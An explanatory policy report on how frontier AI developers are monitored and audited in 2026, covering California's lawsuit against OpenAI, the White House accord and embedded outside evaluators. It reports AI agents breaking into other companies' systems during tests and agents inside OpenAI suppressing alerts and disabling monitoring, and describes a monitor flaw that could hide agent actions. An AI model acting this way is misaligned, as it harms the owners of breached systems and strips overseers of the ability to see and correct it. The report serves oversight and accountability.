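Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. A developer can accurately disclose that it measures nothing after release, and the state has no clear way under the law to object.

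### The case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement so far appears to rely mainly on older laws. Around the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

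Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests properly, and calls the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he also argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed.

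The suit treats poor monitoring as part of OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing. According to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, Bonta stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. If he wins on this point, companies will have a stronger reason to monitor than SB 53 gives them. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, which could cost the company far more than $1 million.

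According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also argues that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Of the known events, this may come closest to SB 53's deception category, provided the agents used deception and the risk was great enough.

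OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Agents from Anthropic, Google and, according to AWP, Meta also broke into other companies' systems during tests, so OpenAI has a point, but its reply doesn't address the allegation that its own monitoring was inadequate. The court has not yet ruled. Like the EU's questions about the incidents, the case concerns tests rather than released models.

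Other state cases do concern a released product. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's behaviour towards its users, with claims that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Measurements of how often ChatGPT behaves as alleged could be important evidence for either side, but the frontier laws don't require OpenAI to produce them.

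### Federal attempts to override the states

A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). Bonta has urged Congress to abandon a later provision, and his office counts three federal attempts to prevent state regulation.

President Trump then signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. According to IAPP, this one relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York and Illinois still passed their laws.

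California, New York and Illinois have so far largely avoided conflicting requirements by copying one another's laws. Supporters of federal rules can still reasonably argue that developers shouldn't have to follow fifty different laws for the same model. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own, and Illinois can do so if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

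Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The federal government could therefore create narrow exceptions through contracts, without passing a law. Congress could go much further and ban state rules on frontier AI. If it did so without writing its own, developers could keep publishing their frameworks, but state attorneys general could no longer use these laws to penalise developers for breaking the promises in those frameworks.

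## Outside auditors and embedded evaluators: the voluntary US commitments of autumn 2026

In September 2026 six technology companies promised to have outsiders check whether their monitoring works, more than a year before Illinois will require audits. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards from the inside. Such checks could provide evidence in place of a company's assurances. But the ones OpenAI has agreed to so far are limited and mostly concern models in training or internal use, and none requires repeated measurement of a released model's behaviour.

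### What an outsider can verify

A company that says it monitors its agents is claiming that the monitor covers the sessions it should and detects misconduct, and that staff act on its alerts. An outsider with enough access can test all of this, using the log comparisons and planted incidents described earlier. Suppose the company claims a 90% detection rate, but the monitor catches only 160 of 200 planted incidents. The claim is almost certainly wrong, because a monitor with a 90% detection rate would catch 160 or fewer less than once in 10,000 such tests. The outsider could also measure how long staff take to respond to the planted incidents.

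Outside testers have rarely had this kind of access. OpenAI has supported independent tests since GPT-4, but those tests were on early versions of its models before deployment. It went further this summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several flaws in the system as it was in July, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

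### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the White House commitments of 2023, aren't among them.

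The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four promises. Each company will:

- run internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that its models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways
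- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work
- designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee all this and receive the reports

The promise about controls goes further than the 2023 commitments, which focused on testing before release. It covers deployment, and includes alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) as well as ability. But like the Seoul commitments, it sets no interval or measure, so a company could claim to keep it by having staff occasionally look through some logs.

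Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a shared measure, such as attempts at unauthorised access per 100,000 agent sessions.

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and sets no penalties. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the argument that the FTC could therefore punish a signatory that breaks its public promises.

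FTC enforcement seems plausible for clear breaches. If a company told customers that an independent evaluator had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could point to a false statement of fact. If the company hired an evaluator for six weeks and then declared its controls "robust", the FTC would have to argue about what "robust" means, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would decide that. It is also unclear whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. A new developer that never signed the commitments would not break a promise by ignoring them.

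### Government access before release

In June Trump had issued Executive Order 14409, which directs a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which companies give the government access to new models only before release, for up to 30 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that participation is voluntary, because an executive order can't create new legal duties by itself. The White House has decided to keep the framework secret.

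Secrecy makes sense for some of the tests, since a published list of hacking challenges would help developers train their models to pass them. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government should publish which abilities trigger a review and how many models it has reviewed, for how long and with what result. She also wants the criteria to account for material changes made after a model's main training, which can alter what the model does without using much computing power.

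The arrangement she describes would not bring officials back once people are using a model. The accord does mention deployment, but it leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they choose.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a more demanding form of outside checking. Under the proposal, as reported by NDTV Profit, every frontier company would give a team of third-party evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and assess the alignment of finished models and training processes. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

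Like the safety teams that Hungary wants the EU to place inside companies, embedded evaluators could watch how staff work as well as test the models.

OpenAI announced its first four assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the long extracts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the evaluators' announcements: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

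| Evaluator | What it examines | Extent | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards models for subverting safeguards, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training runs | Researchers work inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
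| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | One run; a broader check of OpenAI's monitors is only preliminarily agreed | Its findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | One report on the pilot, covering only released models |

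The evaluators will see much that outsiders normally don't. Depending on the assessment, this includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, according to OpenAI. Transluce will be able to read the raw chain of thought of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI still controls what Apollo's researchers can examine. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

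Before Apollo publishes, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because OpenAI dislikes the finding. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor failed for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

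Transluce says it will take disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and will send it the complete, unredacted findings. This gives the board a check on management, provided the committee is willing to overrule executives.

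To limit conflicts of interest, Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest, among other issues. This is reasonable for security but an odd way to ensure independence, since it gives the company under assessment a say in who assesses it.

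### How far this falls short of the pledge

OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments fit the accord's loose wording but don't meet Altman's pledge, and Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read what employees tell each other on OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators. He calls the September pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back.

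OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. A gradual start is defensible when outsiders are handling sensitive systems for the first time. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, but its head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) in EconoTimes, a minor outlet.

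Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but raises a more basic problem: none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had made that task central to his proposal. An evaluator with that task could have checked, for example, whether staff review safeguards when evidence suggests they have stopped working, as the Preparedness Framework requires.

### Whether anyone will measure released models repeatedly

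None of the four has announced plans to do this. OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". METR and Goodfire are looking at training, and Apollo's work ends with internal deployment.

Transluce comes closest, because it can run some of its own tests on the models it has access to and is allowed to publish results only for released models. If it repeated those tests in the follow-up early next year, the public would have two measurements a few months apart. Transluce hasn't promised this, and two measurements would be a very limited record of a product that OpenAI changes all the time. Its review could still be useful for later monitoring, because repeating a poor test every week only produces more poor measurements.

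METR runs a separate review, which it plans to repeat "periodically rather than tied to public releases". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The report assesses risk across each company as a whole and concentrates on the best internal models, so it isn't a regular measurement of what customers use.

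### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading "within days or weeks" as the system and its use change. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from a time-limited audit to continuous verification, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 reflects the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The researchers think all frontier AI developers should begin at this level, and that the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company's risks more as a whole. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them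 in any way that mattered. The researchers don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

OpenAI's assessments seem to be at about AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. The assessors get more access than most outside testers, including raw reasoning and safety case documents, but OpenAI chooses much of the material and each team sees only part of the company's work. METR's Frontier Risk Report is closer to AAL-2 in breadth, though it also relies partly on information provided by companies. The White House accord doesn't require a particular level, so a signatory could probably meet its terms with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

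Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions fail. They propose periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fast.

Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The auditor could then send 3,000 newly drawn requests every night and suspend the finding if refusals fell below 98.5%. If the true rate stayed at 99%, chance would cause a false alarm once or twice a year. If it fell to 98%, the test would detect the drop on the first night about 97% of the time. The auditor could run this test from outside the company and would need only permission to send dangerous requests to the live product. Checking the rate in customers'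 real conversations would require inside access.

### Dependence, confidentiality and a shortage of evaluators

Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, to document its working conditions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard can't stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to be invited back. He also argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

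Some of these gaps are easy to close. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. There is also some evidence that evaluators will criticise the companies they depend on. Transluce publicly denied having employee-like access, and METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company said it hadn't. But there is no way to count the criticisms that evaluators withheld.

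The leverage a company gets from controlling future access is harder to remove, because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can always stop. A law could require audits, as Illinois's will, or let someone other than the company choose the auditor. Someone would also have to check the auditors' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance services and would presumably benefit from stricter requirements. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

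Companies have a fair concern about confidentiality, since an evaluator who works inside OpenAI one month and a rival the next could carry secrets between them. The summer pilot shows that precautions can reduce this risk. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators weren't allowed to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing. Apollo and Transluce negotiated better terms that let them say publicly if redactions affect their conclusions.

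Redactions matter less for a measured rate. A company might have good reason to hide how its monitor works, but the share of staged incidents that the monitor caught would tell a competitor very little. (It could encourage attackers if the share was low, which would justify a short delay while the company fixed the problem.)

Restrictions on conversations with staff are harder to justify. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired Korbak and two other safety researchers for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators, even ones OpenAI has approved.

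There also aren't many qualified evaluators. If each of the accord's six companies wanted four teams the size of Apollo's, they would need 144 people at once. METR already reviews Anthropic's risk reports, examines OpenAI's training and produces its own report on several companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and recommend an accreditation programme and consortia that pool expertise. The shortage is real, although Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work from such a system.

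The shortage is a good reason to start with a few narrow assessments, but a weaker reason to leave out released models, because software can do most of the nightly testing once an auditor has chosen the behaviours to test and checked the grader. A small team could run the same tests on several companies' products and spend its time investigating the results that change.
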